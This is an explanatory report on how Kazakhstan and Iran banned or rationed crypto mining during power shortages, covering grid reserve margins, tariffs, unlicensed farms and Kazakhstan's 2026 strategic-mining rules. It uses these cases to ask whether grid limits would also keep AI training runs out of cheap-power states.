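# Crypto mining bans after power shortages, and whether grid limits would also shut out AI training

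## Background: why miners seek cheap power, and what happens when a grid runs short

Cryptocurrency miners run specialised computers that compete, by repeated guessing, to earn newly issued digital coins, chiefly Bitcoin. Mining takes a great deal of electricity and not much else, so miners gather in cheap-power refuges, which are countries or regions that attract power-hungry computing through cheap electricity and weak rules. Around 2020, Kazakhstan, Iran, Kosovo and Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia on the Black Sea, were all such refuges. All four then ran short of power, and between the end of 2020 and the end of 2021 each of them banned mining or rationed miners' electricity. *Bitcoin mining is being banned in countries across the globe* (Tully, 2022) lists domestic causes: blackouts, expensive imported energy and a hard winter ahead.

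If domestic power shortages led these places to shut out crypto miners, with no foreign state demanding it, shortages might also lead them to shut out the training of large AI models. Whether this follows depends on how miners use power and on what a government can do in the months after a grid runs short.

### What a mining machine does with its electricity

Bitcoin's record of payments grows by one block of transactions about every ten minutes, and the miner who adds the block collects 3.125 new bitcoins plus fees. To add a block, a miner's machine combines the block's data with an arbitrary number and runs the result through a hash function, a formula whose output nobody can predict without computing it. If the output is below a set target, the miner can add the block. Otherwise the machine changes the number and guesses again. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge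 Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) likens this to a lottery in which computing power produces the tickets. At the time, the world's miners were making close to 800 quintillion guesses a second, and finding a winning guess took about 480 sextillion attempts on average. The number of guesses per second is called the hash rate, and a country's share of the world total measures how much mining it hosts.

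Every 2,016 blocks, or roughly two weeks, the Bitcoin software resets the target so that blocks keep arriving at ten-minute intervals however many machines compete. Extra machines therefore split the same payout more ways without producing more coins, and the miners with the cheapest electricity last longest. When a country expels its miners and their machines shut down, the software makes the target easier to hit, and miners elsewhere earn more per guess.

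Electricity is the main running cost of Bitcoin mining. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 49 firms with nearly half of Bitcoin's hash rate. They reported that electricity made up more than 80% of their cash operating expenses and that they paid a median price of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh). Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*, calculated what electricity costs meant for two machines on 6 December 2026, when revenue was at a record low of $19.04 a day for each quadrillion guesses per second.

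| | Antminer S21 XP (newer) | Antminer S19K Pro (older) |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses per second | 270 trillion | 120 trillion |
| Power draw | 3,645 watts | 2,760 watts |
| Revenue per day | $5.14 | $2.28 |
| Power bill per day at 5 cents/kWh | $4.37 | $3.31 |
| Left over per day | $0.77 | −$1.03 |
| Break-even power price | about 5.9 cents/kWh | about 3.5 cents/kWh |

A difference of two or three cents in the price of power decides whether a machine earns or loses money, even before counting repairs, extra cooling or the machine itself. Miners therefore have a strong reason to move, and little ties them to one place. They connect to the network remotely, so they can choose a site for its power price and policies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) points out. Their computers also run in basic buildings and tolerate interruptions,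 according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. The article cites a preliminary Cambridge estimate that miners worldwide were using about 190 terawatt-hours a year in December 2025, equivalent to a steady draw of about 22 gigawatts.

The speed of such moves matters as much as their size. According to Tully, about 90,000 machines reached Kazakhstan within a few months of China's 2021 mining ban. Each machine draws 1.4 to 3 kilowatts, depending on the model, so together they would have added about 125 to 270 megawatts (MW) of demand in less time than it takes to build a power station.

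### How a grid runs short

Oxford Policy Management's *Power Sector Topic Guide* states that generation must match demand "at every single point in time". When users draw more than the power stations supply, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls. If it falls too far, protective equipment disconnects power stations to prevent damage, which widens the gap and can black out a whole country. Grid operators prevent this by cutting off some users first. Rationing means planning these cuts and choosing which users lose power.

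A grid's reserve margin is its available generating capacity minus peak demand, as a percentage of peak demand. Planners want a margin because power stations break down, rivers run low and cold spells can be colder than forecast. NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, rates its *M 1 Reserve Margin* measure red if even one large region reports an inadequate margin.

Suppose a country's electricity demand peaks at 1,000 MW on winter evenings, and its power stations can deliver 1,050 MW. Miners then install machines that draw 80 MW day and night, including at the evening peak.

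- Margin before: (1,050 − 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 5%
- Margin after: (1,050 − 1,080) ÷ 1,080 = −2.8%

The country is now 30 MW short. The shortage occurs only when everybody else uses more than 970 MW, so at three in the morning there is probably enough power for everyone.

New power stations would close the gap, but not this winter. When South Africa's grid nearly collapsed, the state utility Eskom began building two large coal plants that would take a few years to finish. Meanwhile the country rationed power, which hit its mineral mines especially hard, according to *Best Practices for Market-Based Power Rationing* by ESMAP, the World Bank's energy assistance programme. Investors also hesitate to build for a customer who may leave. Tully quotes the head of Iceland's national power company as saying, "Nobody would build a power plant for Bitcoin." The World Bank's *Managing an Electricity Shortfall*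 (2010) is a guide to short- and medium-term measures, which come down to four for the invented country.

The utility can import 30 MW if a neighbour has that much to spare on the same cold evening and the line can carry it. At a hypothetical import price of 15 cents per kWh, this costs $4,500 an hour. If the utility sells that power to miners at 5 cents per kWh, it recovers $1,500 an hour.

It can ration power by switching off either 30 MW of homes in rotation or 30 of the miners' 80 MW. Either cut balances the grid but leaves no margin, so the next breakdown at the peak means another cut. With capacity fixed at 1,050 MW, restoring the 5% margin requires peak demand to return to 1,000 MW, so all 80 MW of mining must go off. A government that starts by cutting miners' power for a few evening hours therefore has a reason to restrict them further.

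It can raise prices. Maurer, Pereira and Rosenblatt (2005), in *Implementing Power Rationing in a Sensible Way*, argue that rationing through price signals can be financially sustainable and fair. A special tariff for miners would spare households the increase, but it is hard to set because mining income can change sharply within a week. On Belov's figures, a tariff of 6 cents would have made both machines unprofitable on 6 December. A week earlier, when the same computing power earned $25.93 a day instead of $19.04, the newer machine could have covered a tariff of 8 cents.

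Sources disagree about whether miners respond to electricity prices at all. The economist Alex de Vries told Tully that miners have no incentive to shut down at peak times, because expensive machines earn most when they never stop. But *An Econometric Analysis of Large Flexible Cryptocurrency-mining Consumers in Electricity Markets* (Majumder and Aravena, 2024) found that in the short term the consumption of large Texas miners follows temperature and electricity prices, and has no direct correlation with cryptocurrency exchange rates. The Congressional Research Service explains that miners in Texas can avoid peak charges by switching off, resell their power at a profit and sometimes collect payments for being ready to stop. A miner on a flat, subsidised tariff has none of these incentives, so de Vries is probably right about such miners.

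Finally, the country can ban mining. In principle, this removes all 80 MW, but the country also loses what miners paid for surplus power at night. Some owners may carry on as unlicensed miners, without the permit or power contract that the law requires. If more than 50 MW stays connected in this way, the country will still be short of power at the peak and will no longer know where the mining load is.

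### Who pays for the cheap power

Many governments hold electricity prices below the cost of supply to help households and industry. That gap can account for all of a miner's profit. Suppose a kilowatt-hour costs 9 cents to produce and deliver but sells for 4. The newer of Belov's two machines would run at a loss if its owner paid 9 cents. At 4 cents it makes a profit of $1.64 a day, while the supplier loses 5 cents on each of the about 87 kWh the machine uses, or $4.37 a day. For 80 MW of machines running all year, the supplier loses about $35 million. Taxpayers or other customers cover that loss, unless the utility skips repairs and lets the grid decay.

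Electricity that miners don't pay for is even more attractive, because they keep all the revenue and can profit from machines that would lose money everywhere else. Tully describes mining as especially strong in northern Kosovo, where Serbs who do not recognise the Kosovar state refuse to pay for electricity.

Miners can raise other customers' costs even where they pay in full for their own power. Lee, Wu and Dessler (2023), in *A quantification of how much crypto-miners are driving up the wholesale cost*, estimated that each gigawatt of mining raises wholesale prices on the main Texas grid by 2%. If a utility builds new plant or lines to serve miners, it may raise everyone's rates to recover the money. The Congressional Research Service also notes that a utility that can serve miners with what it already has may instead sell more power and cut its rates. This requires spare capacity, which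 miners use up as more of them arrive.

### The argument from mining to AI

A training run is the continuous computation that produces an AI model, and it occupies many chips for weeks or months. Most monitoring schemes reviewed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assume that the most advanced runs take place in large, identifiable data centres. People fear that a developer could escape this oversight by training in a state that provides power with little scrutiny.

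The mining bans suggest a reason to fear this less:

1. When power runs short, governments cut the large users they can best spare, without outside pressure.
2. Those cuts really close the country to that use.
3. AI training is as easy to spare as mining.
4. A serious training run needs more power than such a host can supply.

Therefore grid limits alone will close cheap-power refuges to AI training.

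Outside pressure means demands, conditions, sanctions or export controls from another state or an international body. Blackouts, angry households and a utility in debt are domestic pressures. A foreign event can set off domestic pressures without being outside pressure itself. China's ban on mining, for example, sent miners to Kazakhstan but placed no demands on the Kazakh government. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that export controls remain relevant even as new methods let developers spread training over several sites. If the argument that grid limits would also shut out AI training is sound, places with cheap power would close to it whether or not anyone used export controls.

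"Close" can mean three things. A government may bar new users and leave existing ones alone, roughly as happened in Iceland in December 2021, when the national power company stopped taking requests from new miners. It may cut off power to existing users. Or the activity may actually stop, which is harder to achieve. Iran ordered two halts to mining in 2021, but well over 60% of its mining was already illegal, by Tully's figures. For AI, timing also matters, because a power cut can stop a training run only if it comes before the model is finished.

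Grid limits could stop an AI training run in two ways. If the run needs more power than the host has, it can't start, whatever the government prefers. If the host could power it at the expense of homes and factories, the outcome depends on whether the government would cut off AI as readily as it cut off mining, and whether the cut would hold. A developer might avoid both obstacles with its own power plants, which would serve one data centre without drawing on the public grid. Splitting a training run among data centres at several sites would take less power from each grid, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it is unclear how far training with so little communication between sites can keep up with the most advanced models.

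## Kazakhstan: miners welcomed, rationed, cut off and readmitted on conditions

Kazakhstan had surplus electricity when crypto miners first came. Much of its heavy industry had declined after the Soviet Union collapsed, but the coal-fired power stations in the north-east were still running. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Bitcoin Mining Was Booming in Kazakhstan. Then It Was Gone* (2023), miners began to arrive in 2017 and found cheap power, empty industrial buildings and a stable government with loose rules. By the autumn of 2021 the surplus was gone.

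### From legalisation to rationing

According to IntelliNews, the central bank called for a ban on mining in 2018, but parliament legalised it in 2020. The Ministry of Digital Development's *On approval of the Rules for informing about digital mining activities* (2020) required miners only to notify the ministry. Officials hoped for investment. The digital development minister, Bagdat Musin, counted 13 mining farms worth $188 million and expected $1.2 billion by 2025. Astana Hub, a state technology incubator, offered tax breaks open to data centres, and about 100 mining-related businesses used them to import machines and transformers duty-free. The incubator's head later told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that nobody there had foreseen the problem with such heavy energy users.

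After China's ban in May 2021, so many miners came to Kazakhstan that within months only the United States hosted more mining. Kazakhstan's electricity demand normally grows by 1% or 2% a year. On 30 September, the energy minister reported 7% growth and attributed it to mining, and the grid operator KEGOC confirmed a power shortage (Government of Kazakhstan, 2021). CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan's Crypto Miners Face New Regulations After Contributing to Power Shortages* reported that by November the minister put the growth at 8%, or 1,000 to 1,200 MW.

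The shortage was worst in the south because most of the coal plants are in the north, and the Soviet-era lines can't carry enough of their power to the southern cities. Almaty, the largest southern city, had a total blackout in mid-July. In September KEGOC began cutting off some miners, mainly in the south. On 1 October the energy ministry published a draft law that would have limited new mining farms to 1 MW each and 100 MW in total for two years, while letting existing farms carry on.

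Two weeks later, on 14 October, large units broke down at two power plants and a boiler stopped at a third, which together took more than 1,000 MW off the grid, as Forkast reported from KEGOC's statements. The next day KEGOC announced that it was rationing customers who drew more than their planned amount. It did not single out miners, and other users also had planned outages. But Didar Bekbau, co-founder of the mining company Xive, told CoinDesk that miners were a low priority for the government and the first it cut off. Enegix, which hosted other people's machines and owned the country's largest farm, lost power for four to six hours a day at peak times. The longest shutdown that CoinDesk's interviewees knew of lasted two days, and two miners denied having had any forced cuts. Xive's southern farm went without grid power for weeks, and on 24 November the company announced that it was closing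 the farm.

Kazakhstan also turned to imports. *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned* (McGregor, 2021) reports that in late October the Russian state-controlled company Inter RAO announced it would sell electricity to Kazakhstan for the winter. Kazakhstan was paying high prices for this power while supplying miners cheaply.

The government still wanted to keep the industry. On 29 October President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the energy minister to draw up rules under which law-abiding miners could continue without further restrictions. One reason was tax revenue from mining, which a government report that month forecast at $1.5 billion over five years. In November, however, Tokayev complained that the country had so far seen practically no financial return.

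Miners had to pay a new fee of 1 tenge (about 0.23 US cents) per kWh from January 2022, under a law Tokayev signed in June 2021. The miners CoinDesk interviewed welcomed it, since a government that taxes an industry probably doesn't intend to ban it. Registered miners were using about 600 MW, so the fee would have raised only about $12 million a year. The forecast implied $300 million a year, nearly all of which would have had to come from other taxes or from much more mining.

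### Protests, cut-off and blackout in January 2022

In the first days of 2022, a demonstration over rising fuel prices grew into mass protests about living standards, corruption and the lingering influence of the former president, Nursultan Nazarbayev. Riot police and then Russian soldiers put the protests down in Almaty, and at least 225 people died. Miners were hardly a target of the protests. According to the Pulitzer Center, power cuts were one of many failures that had eroded trust in the government, but they were not the main cause of the unrest. Some news reports, less carefully, described the violence as a reaction to energy shortages.

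The protests affected miners indirectly. Tokayev had to show that he was breaking with Nazarbayev's circle, and some people connected to that circle owned unlicensed mining farms, which Kazakhs call "grey". Those owners lost their protection just as the grid was failing again.

Three generating units at three power stations in the north-east broke down within about twelve hours on 18 and 19 January, while two more units were already under repair, according to KEGOC's *Situation in Kazakhstan Unified Power System (UPS) as of 19 January 2022* (2022). CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January* (2022) reports that KEGOC cancelled all planned supply to miners from 24 to 31 January in a memo dated 21 January. The head of the miners' association told Neftegaz.RU that the power had already stopped on 17 January. ForkLog's *Power outages for miners in Kazakhstan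 extended for another week* reports that KEGOC then extended the cut-off to 7 February.

At 11:59 on 25 January, southern Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan lost power. The three countries share a Soviet-era network, so when a power station in one of them fails, electricity flows in from the others. KEGOC traced the blackout to a fault at the Syrdarya plant in Uzbekistan, which removed more than 1,500 MW. The extra flow overloaded the 500-kilovolt line that carries power from northern Kazakhstan to the south. According to the Government of Kazakhstan (2022), automatic equipment then split the line, which saved the southern zone and its 3,200 MW load from a complete shutdown. Southern Kazakhstan had power again by 16:00.

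Miners are unlikely to have triggered this blackout. KEGOC said it had not attributed the emergency to them, and Bloomberg's *Kazakhstan Unplugged Bitcoin Miners Before Blackout Hit Region* reports that it had cut off the registered ones at least a day earlier. In *Депутатский запрос* (2022), a query to the government, members of the Parliament of Kazakhstan blamed the accident on repeated overloading of the north–south line, after demand in the south had grown by 12% in a year, and on a lack of power stations that can change their output quickly. The best case against miners is that those who had set up in the south presumably added to that strain in the months before the blackout. But they can't have triggered it unless many unlicensed farms were still running there.

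### How much of the shortage was mining

The case against miners is stronger for the winter as a whole. The Government of Kazakhstan's *О проблемах теплоэнергетики в Казахстане* (2022), a briefing note on the state of the power stations, puts available capacity at 20.1 gigawatts, but only about 15 gigawatts were working on 11 February. The government's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining* records that officials added up what they had taken away from miners that same month. The table compares these figures with the autumn estimates.

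| Load or loss | Megawatts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Registered miners, autumn 2021 | 600 | CoinDesk |
| Unlicensed miners, energy minister's estimate | 340 | CoinDesk |
| Unlicensed miners, vice-minister's upper estimate | 1,000–1,200 | CoinDesk |
| Capacity lost at three plants, 14 October 2021 | over 1,000 | Forkast |
| Capacity available on paper but not working, 11 February 2022 | about 5,000 | Government of Kazakhstan |
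| KEGOC's limits on miners, by February 2022 | 380 | Government of Kazakhstan |
| Unlicensed farms stopped, 18–20 February 2022 | 202 | Government of Kazakhstan |

In October 2021, mining and plant breakdowns contributed about equally to the power shortage. The grid operator, KEGOC, reported that miners were using more than 1,000 MW and that breakdowns had cut generation by more than 1,000 MW. Without the miners, the grid would have been no worse off after the breakdowns than it was before them. But KEGOC had declared a shortage two weeks before the breakdowns, so growth in demand alone had already used up the reserve margin, at least at some hours and in some places.

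The official figures don't quite show that all of this growth came from mining. The minister blamed miners for an extra 1,000 to 1,200 MW, but he estimated that they were using only 940 MW in total, and some had been in the country since 2017. Either there was more unlicensed mining than he thought, or other users were also using more power.

The annual total allows a rough check. According to the briefing note, Kazakhstan consumed 113.89 billion kWh in 2021, 6.1% more than in 2020. The increase of about 6.5 billion kWh is equivalent to a steady 750 MW. Ordinary growth of 1% to 2% would account for 120 to 245 MW, leaving 500 to 630 MW. Most of the new miners came after May, so that average over the whole year is consistent with mining having added roughly 1,000 MW by the autumn. The minister was probably about right on the amount and too low on unlicensed miners.

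By late January the power stations were the larger problem. The 5,000 MW of capacity that was not working was nearly three times the highest estimate of all mining's power use. That figure overstates the breakdowns, because it includes planned repairs and renewable sources that the government did not count on. But KEGOC attributed the shortage mainly to the high rate of faults at power plants. It also extended the miners' cut-off for another week after all the registered miners had been disconnected, so removing them had not balanced the grid. According to CoinDesk, the World Bank had warned in 2017 of a coming deficit. Mining seems to have brought that deficit forward by some years, and old power stations then made it worse.

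KEGOC had good reason to cut off miners, regardless of how much they had contributed to the shortage. It could remove 380 MW of demand by sending them a letter, without disconnecting homes, while repairing a coal plant would take more than a week.

The Kazakh press has also linked crypto mining to a later disaster. In late November 2022, at −30°C, the north-eastern town of Ekibastuz lost power and heating, and some apartment buildings had no heating for weeks. *How cryptocurrency mining froze a Kazakh city* (Khodjayev, 2023) concludes that mining "probably inflicted damage" on the town. The evidence comes from a single local news site, Exclusive.KZ, which alleged that the town's main heating plant had diverted capacity to mining and that investigative journalists had found a mining farm on the heating utility's property in April 2022.

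A plant that produces both heat and electricity can make less of one to make more of the other, so the story is possible. But Khodjayev has no figure for how much power the farm used and no proof that it was still running in November. He also suggests that local officials had taken over farms abandoned by foreign miners, but this is a guess. Worn-out equipment is a simpler explanation, and the published evidence is not enough to blame the heating failure on mining.

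### What happened to the miners who were cut off

Many owners expected KEGOC to restore their power in February 2022, but for most of them the temporary cut became permanent. Investigators stopped 34 unlicensed farms in three days that month. By the end of April more than 100 had closed, some under threat of punishment. The Financial Monitoring Agency listed Nazarbayev's brother among the people who had shut their farms "voluntarily". Astana Hub expelled about 100 mining-related companies and billed some of them for the import taxes they had avoided.

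Registered miners suffered too, although Tokayev had promised to leave them alone. The authorities gave each industry an electricity quota and ranked mining last, so most miners could get no power from the domestic grid. Registered miners complained that the government was punishing them for the unlicensed farms and for its own neglect of the power stations. The complaint has some merit, since their farms were the easiest to find and switch off.

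Enegix's farm near Ekibastuz drew 150 MW at full power, five times the town's peak demand. Because miners were last in line for electricity, by October 2022 the farm was running at a fraction of full power, only from midnight to eight in the morning and at weekends, on electricity imported from Russia. The company still planned to add 50 MW because its manager expected bans in other countries to drive miners back to Kazakhstan.

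Other miners dismantled their farms or left the country. On the edge of the same town, BTC.kz was taking apart a farm that had once held 10,500 machines, and its workforce had fallen from 70 to 30. After a friend in the government warned that worse was coming, the mining group BigBlock Datacenter drove its computers to Siberia in a small truck. According to its co-founder, many of his colleagues lost their machines to customs officers on the way.

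No foreign state seems to have asked for any of this. KEGOC and the ministers gave domestic reasons throughout: a shortage, old plants, theft of power and missing taxes. Russia even helped some miners keep operating by selling them electricity after Kazakhstan's grid had cut them off. Kazakhstan is good evidence for the first premise of the argument about AI, that governments short of power will, without outside pressure, cut off the users they can best spare. It is weaker evidence for the second premise, that such cuts close a country to those users, because the government soon began to write rules for letting miners back in.

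### The 2023 law: leftover power at a price

Parliament's lower house approved a law on digital assets in December 2022, and it took effect in 2023. Miners now needed a licence instead of the old notice to the ministry. ForkLog's *Kazakhstan approves tax regime for crypto miners* describes two kinds of licence, one for owners of mining data centres, who can claim a quota of grid electricity, and one for owners of machines who rent space in somebody else's data centre, who can't. Заң және Құқық's *Article 8. Digital mining activities of the Law on Digital Assets* also requires every miner to work through a mining pool, a company that combines many miners' guesses and shares out the coins. Since the state accredits the pools, it can see how much each miner earns.

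Daniyar Mubarakov, head of the miners' association, explained the rules on electricity in Interfax-Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan is shifting from restricting cryptocurrency mining to its developing* (2025). Miners may use four sources:

- surplus from the national grid, which they bid for at auction
- imports from neighbouring countries
- power plants of their own that have no connection to the grid
- renewable plants that have no investment agreement with the state

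The surplus is the electricity the country produces minus what everyone except miners consumes. There is usually some at night and little or none during the day. When a power station breaks down, the surplus shrinks and miners lose their supply before anyone else. In effect, the law turned the emergency measure of January 2022 into a permanent order of priority.

The government also made mining more expensive. By April 2025 miners paid a levy of 2 tenge per kWh of grid power, twice the 2022 fee, but only 1 tenge for power from outside the grid. They had to sell 75% of their coins through exchanges in Astana's financial centre, although Mubarakov said those exchanges sometimes had too few buyers. They were not allowed to run any other business in their data centres, so they could not use spare space for AI servers.

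Mubarakov represents the industry and wanted most of these rules relaxed, but his figures suggest that the rules kept miners away. The country had 195 registered miners in 2022 and 55 in 2024. By August 2026 the number had risen to 78 companies, according to the newspaper Ак Жайык's *Казахстанские майнеры добыли 7,2 тысячи биткоинов за три с половиной года*. It reports that licensed pools mined 7,200 bitcoins between 2023 and May 2026, and that miners paid 35 billion tenge in taxes. That is about $75 million at the August 2026 exchange rate, or a twentieth of what the government hoped in 2021 to collect over five years.

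### Strategic mining since July 2026

The government turned back towards miners because receipts were low and power stations were old. In March 2025 Tokayev called for more liberal rules. The energy ministry was working on a scheme in which investors would pay for new units at existing power stations, sell 70% of the extra electricity directly to data centres and supply the other 30% to the grid. The scheme would add capacity before it added much load, whereas in 2021 the load had come first.

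The Government of Kazakhstan's *Правила осуществления стратегического цифрового майнинга* (2026), or rules on strategic digital mining, took effect on 28 July 2026. They go further by reserving for miners 300 MW of existing capacity at a single coal-fired plant, Ekibastuz GRES-1. Qualifying miners buy electricity directly from the plant under ten-year contracts, at no more than the state's price ceiling for the plant. In 2026 such ceilings range from 1.46 to 56.63 tenge per kWh (about 0.3 to 12 US cents), depending on the type of producer, according to *Kazakhstan Turns to Strategic Mining to Boost Crypto Reserves* (Kemelova, 2026).

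The conditions favour very large companies. An applicant must own a mining data centre of at least 150 MW, and the ministry told Kemelova's paper that the whole centre must be at one address, so several small farms can't combine to qualify. Enegix's entire farm in 2022 would only just have been big enough. Each machine must make at least 150 trillion guesses per second, which admits the S21 XP, the newer of the two machines in Belov's comparison, but excludes the older S19K Pro.

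In return, the miner gives the state 10% of the coins left after paying for electricity, grid services and the tax on both. The coins go into a national crypto reserve. Because the cost of power is deducted first, the state's income depends heavily on the coin price. On Belov's figures, an S21 XP running on electricity that cost 4 cents per kWh, including delivery, would have earned $1.64 after those costs on 6 December 2026, and the state would have received 16 cents of it. At 6 cents per kWh, the state would have received nothing.

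If such machines filled all 300 MW at 4 cents, the reserve would gain about $5 million a year. *В Казахстане намерены использовать попутный газ для майнинга криптовалют* (2026), from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, reports that the ministry expects a total economic effect of $156 million over seven years, or about $22 million a year. Kazakhstan would need much higher coin prices or large benefits besides the coins to reach that figure.

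A first project of 90 MW began on 12 September. This is below the 150 MW minimum, but the minimum applies to the data centre's capacity, and a miner may run part of the centre on strategic power and the rest under the ordinary rules.

Strategic miners have higher priority for power than ordinary ones. The standard contract entitles them to uninterrupted power within their quota, and the commission that grants the quota can't normally reduce it without their consent. However, the contract also allows the supplier to restrict or suspend supply in cases that Kazakh law provides for. Even with ten years of cheap electricity, strategic miners could therefore be cut off as miners were in January 2022. One of the units that failed on 18 January 2022 was at GRES-1, the plant that now has to supply all 300 MW. KEGOC has a seat on the commission and can object to a quota before the miner starts drawing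 power. Miners may use the electricity only for strategic mining, so they can't train AI models with it.

The government's other plan is to power mining without the national grid, using gas that comes up from oil wells. Where a field has no good use for this gas, the producer burns it off or pumps it back underground. On 8 July 2026 Tokayev signed a decree that lets oil companies turn it into off-grid electricity for mining, according to Interfax-Kazakhstan (2026). Gizzat Baitursynov, the vice-minister responsible for AI and digital development, told the government on 15 September that a miner makes a deal with the oil producer and sets up a stand-alone power station at the field. Mubarakov had estimated in 2025 that about 100 MW might become available this way, and the ministry is considering the same approach for methane from coal mines.

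At the same meeting the prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, said that increasing mining capacity was no longer the priority. Forbes.kz's *Газ и уголь будут использоваться для майнинга в Казахстане* (2026) quotes him as wanting control over energy consumption, transparent taxation and a place for the industry in the world's digital economy. Kazakhstan thus has three classes of miner. Ordinary licence holders bid for the grid's surplus power, strategic miners pay in coins for a reserved supply, and miners with their own generation at an oil field would have a supply that KEGOC could not cut in the next shortage.

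## Iran: seasonal bans on licensed miners and a larger hidden industry

Iran's government licensed miners and switched them off when power ran short, but most of the country's mining took place in small hidden farms whose owners grid operators could not contact by letter. Inspectors closed 1,620 illegal farms over the 18 months to January 2021, according to Unlock Blockchain (2021). Together these used 250 MW, or about 0.15 MW each. The unlicensed farms that investigators stopped in Kazakhstan in February 2022 averaged about 6 MW, which made them big enough to find.

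### Mining as a way around sanctions

Iran legalised mining in July 2019, largely because sanctions make it hard for the country to sell oil and use foreign banks. Miners can turn Iranian electricity into coins that people abroad accept as payment. Ella Rosenberg, a researcher at an Israeli think tank, explains the scheme in Ynet's *The black market drain*. Miners need a permit from the industry ministry and must sell their coins to the central bank, which uses the proceeds to pay for imports and support the currency.

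Licensed miners also had to pay more for power than other users. The Block's *Iran decides power tariffs for crypto miners; cabinet approval pending* (2019) reports that a government commission based the miners' tariff on the price of exported electricity, which varies with fuel prices around the Persian Gulf. By the summer of 2020, the government had cut the tariff for registered miners by 47%, according to the Middle East Institute. *The Capacity of Iran's Legal System to Prevent the Environmental Impacts* (Zarghani Shiraz, Shirazian and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule the energy ministry adopted the following winter, which charged miners half the export rate in off-peak hours and barred them from using grid power at peak times. Miners may also run their own generators or renewable plants, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran imposes ban on promoting and training cryptomining* (2024).

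Few miners took up the offer on a large scale. The government issued more than 1,000 licences, but Blockworks' *Iran Cracks Down on Crypto Miners as Electricity Demand Surges* reports only 118 licensed centres in June 2022. It also cites an estimate by the analytics firm Chainalysis that mining brought $186 million into Iranian cryptocurrency services between 2015 and 2021, or about $30 million a year, which is very little for a country trying to replace lost oil sales.

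Outside pressure on Iran, in the form of sanctions, favoured mining because it gave the government a reason to keep an industry that the grid could barely carry. Sanctions also held back the grid. Sykes (2021), in *Blaming its energy usage, Iran bans crypto mining after widespread blackouts*, points out that reviving the 2015 nuclear deal, which Iran was then negotiating, would have let foreign companies invest in its power network. No foreign state appears to have asked for the mining bans. In mid-2026 the United States imposed sanctions on Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026) reports that Washington accused the exchange of processing hundreds of millions of dollars for the central bank and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful branch of the armed forces. Those sanctions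 may make mined coins harder to spend, but they don't restrict mining.

### What the bans could save

In late May 2021, unplanned blackouts hit Tehran and several other large cities. Energy Minister Reza Ardakanian apologised on 25 May, and the next day President Hassan Rouhani banned all mining until 22 September. Rouhani said licensed miners used 300 MW and unlicensed ones about 2,000 MW, according to CoinDesk's *Iran Bans All Crypto Mining for the Summer* (2021).

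The ban probably removed very little load by itself. The New Arab's *Iran temporarily bans cryptocurrency mining after blackouts* reports that licensed farms had voluntarily shut down by the previous Saturday, and the unlicensed ones were already breaking the rules. The order mainly stopped licensed farms from restarting before the autumn.

The government let licensed miners return on 22 September 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Iran ban on cryptocurrency mining*. In late December it stopped them again, until 6 March 2022, to free 209 MW for households. It cut them off a third time on 22 June 2022, when the energy ministry expected demand to pass 63,000 MW that week. The ban on mining during peak demand also applied between these orders, and bne IntelliNews describes it as still in force in December 2024.

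Peak demand has since passed 70,000 MW. The table sets officials' estimates of mining against that figure.

| Date | Who gave the estimate | Mining covered | Load (MW) | Share of 70,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Tavanir, the state power company | All | 500–600 | 0.7–0.9% |
| May 2021 | Tavanir | Licensed | 209 | 0.3% |
| May 2021 | President Rouhani | Licensed | 300 | 0.4% |
| May 2021 | President Rouhani | Unlicensed | 2,000 | 2.9% |
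| December 2021 | Iran Grid Management Company | Unlicensed | over 600 | 0.9% |
| July 2025 | Tavanir | All | nearly 2,000 | 2.9% |
| Late 2025 | Tehran's electricity distributor | All, over 95% of machines unlicensed | over 1,400 | 2.0% |

Rouhani's figures equal 0.5% of the 63,000 MW demand forecast for June 2022 for licensed miners and 3.2% for unlicensed ones. The shares were slightly higher in 2021 because demand was lower. Stopping every miner in the country might have prevented blackouts on a day when the grid was narrowly short, but stopping only the licensed ones would seldom have made a difference.

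Other causes of the shortage were larger. MEES, an energy newsletter, reports that drought had halved Iran's hydroelectric production in 2021. Rouhani called drought the main cause of the blackouts, according to Public Radio of Armenia's *Iran bans cryptocurrency mining for four months after blackouts*. If he was right about that and about how much power mining used, the drought had deprived the grid of more than 2,300 MW, over seven times what licensed miners used. Hot weather and growing industrial demand added to the shortage.

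In winter the problem is a shortage of fuel. Iran's power stations run largely on gas, which homes also need for heating, so when gas runs short some stations burn liquid fuel instead. Tavanir said the winter ban was meant to save that fuel, according to FX Empire's *Iran temporarily stops authorized crypto mining to save energy for winter*. At 35% efficiency, and with about 10 kWh of heat per litre, a plant burns roughly 1.4 million litres a day to supply 209 MW. Even a small cut in demand helps in winter because the fuel saved adds up over weeks, whereas in summer a cut helps only during the hours of shortage.

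By 2025 the shortage was far larger than anything licensed miners could have caused. Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran's power shortage* (2025) quotes Mohammad Allahdad, a deputy director of Tavanir, as saying that mining used nearly 2,000 MW and accounted for up to 20% of the power deficit. His figures imply a deficit of at least 10,000 MW, so switching off 300 MW of licensed mining would have closed at most about 3% of it. Import links could supply more than that, with 500 MW from Turkey and an expected 140 MW from Azerbaijan that summer, according to the Stimson Center's *Iran turns to Turkey and Azerbaijan amid energy shortages*.

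### Whether miners took the blame for poor investment

Officials had a motive to exaggerate how much power miners used. NDTV reports that the 2021 blackouts came a month before a presidential election and drew wide criticism. Hidden miners who steal subsidised power are an easier target for public anger than underfunded power stations. Tavanir also had a motive, because high estimates made its own failures look smaller.

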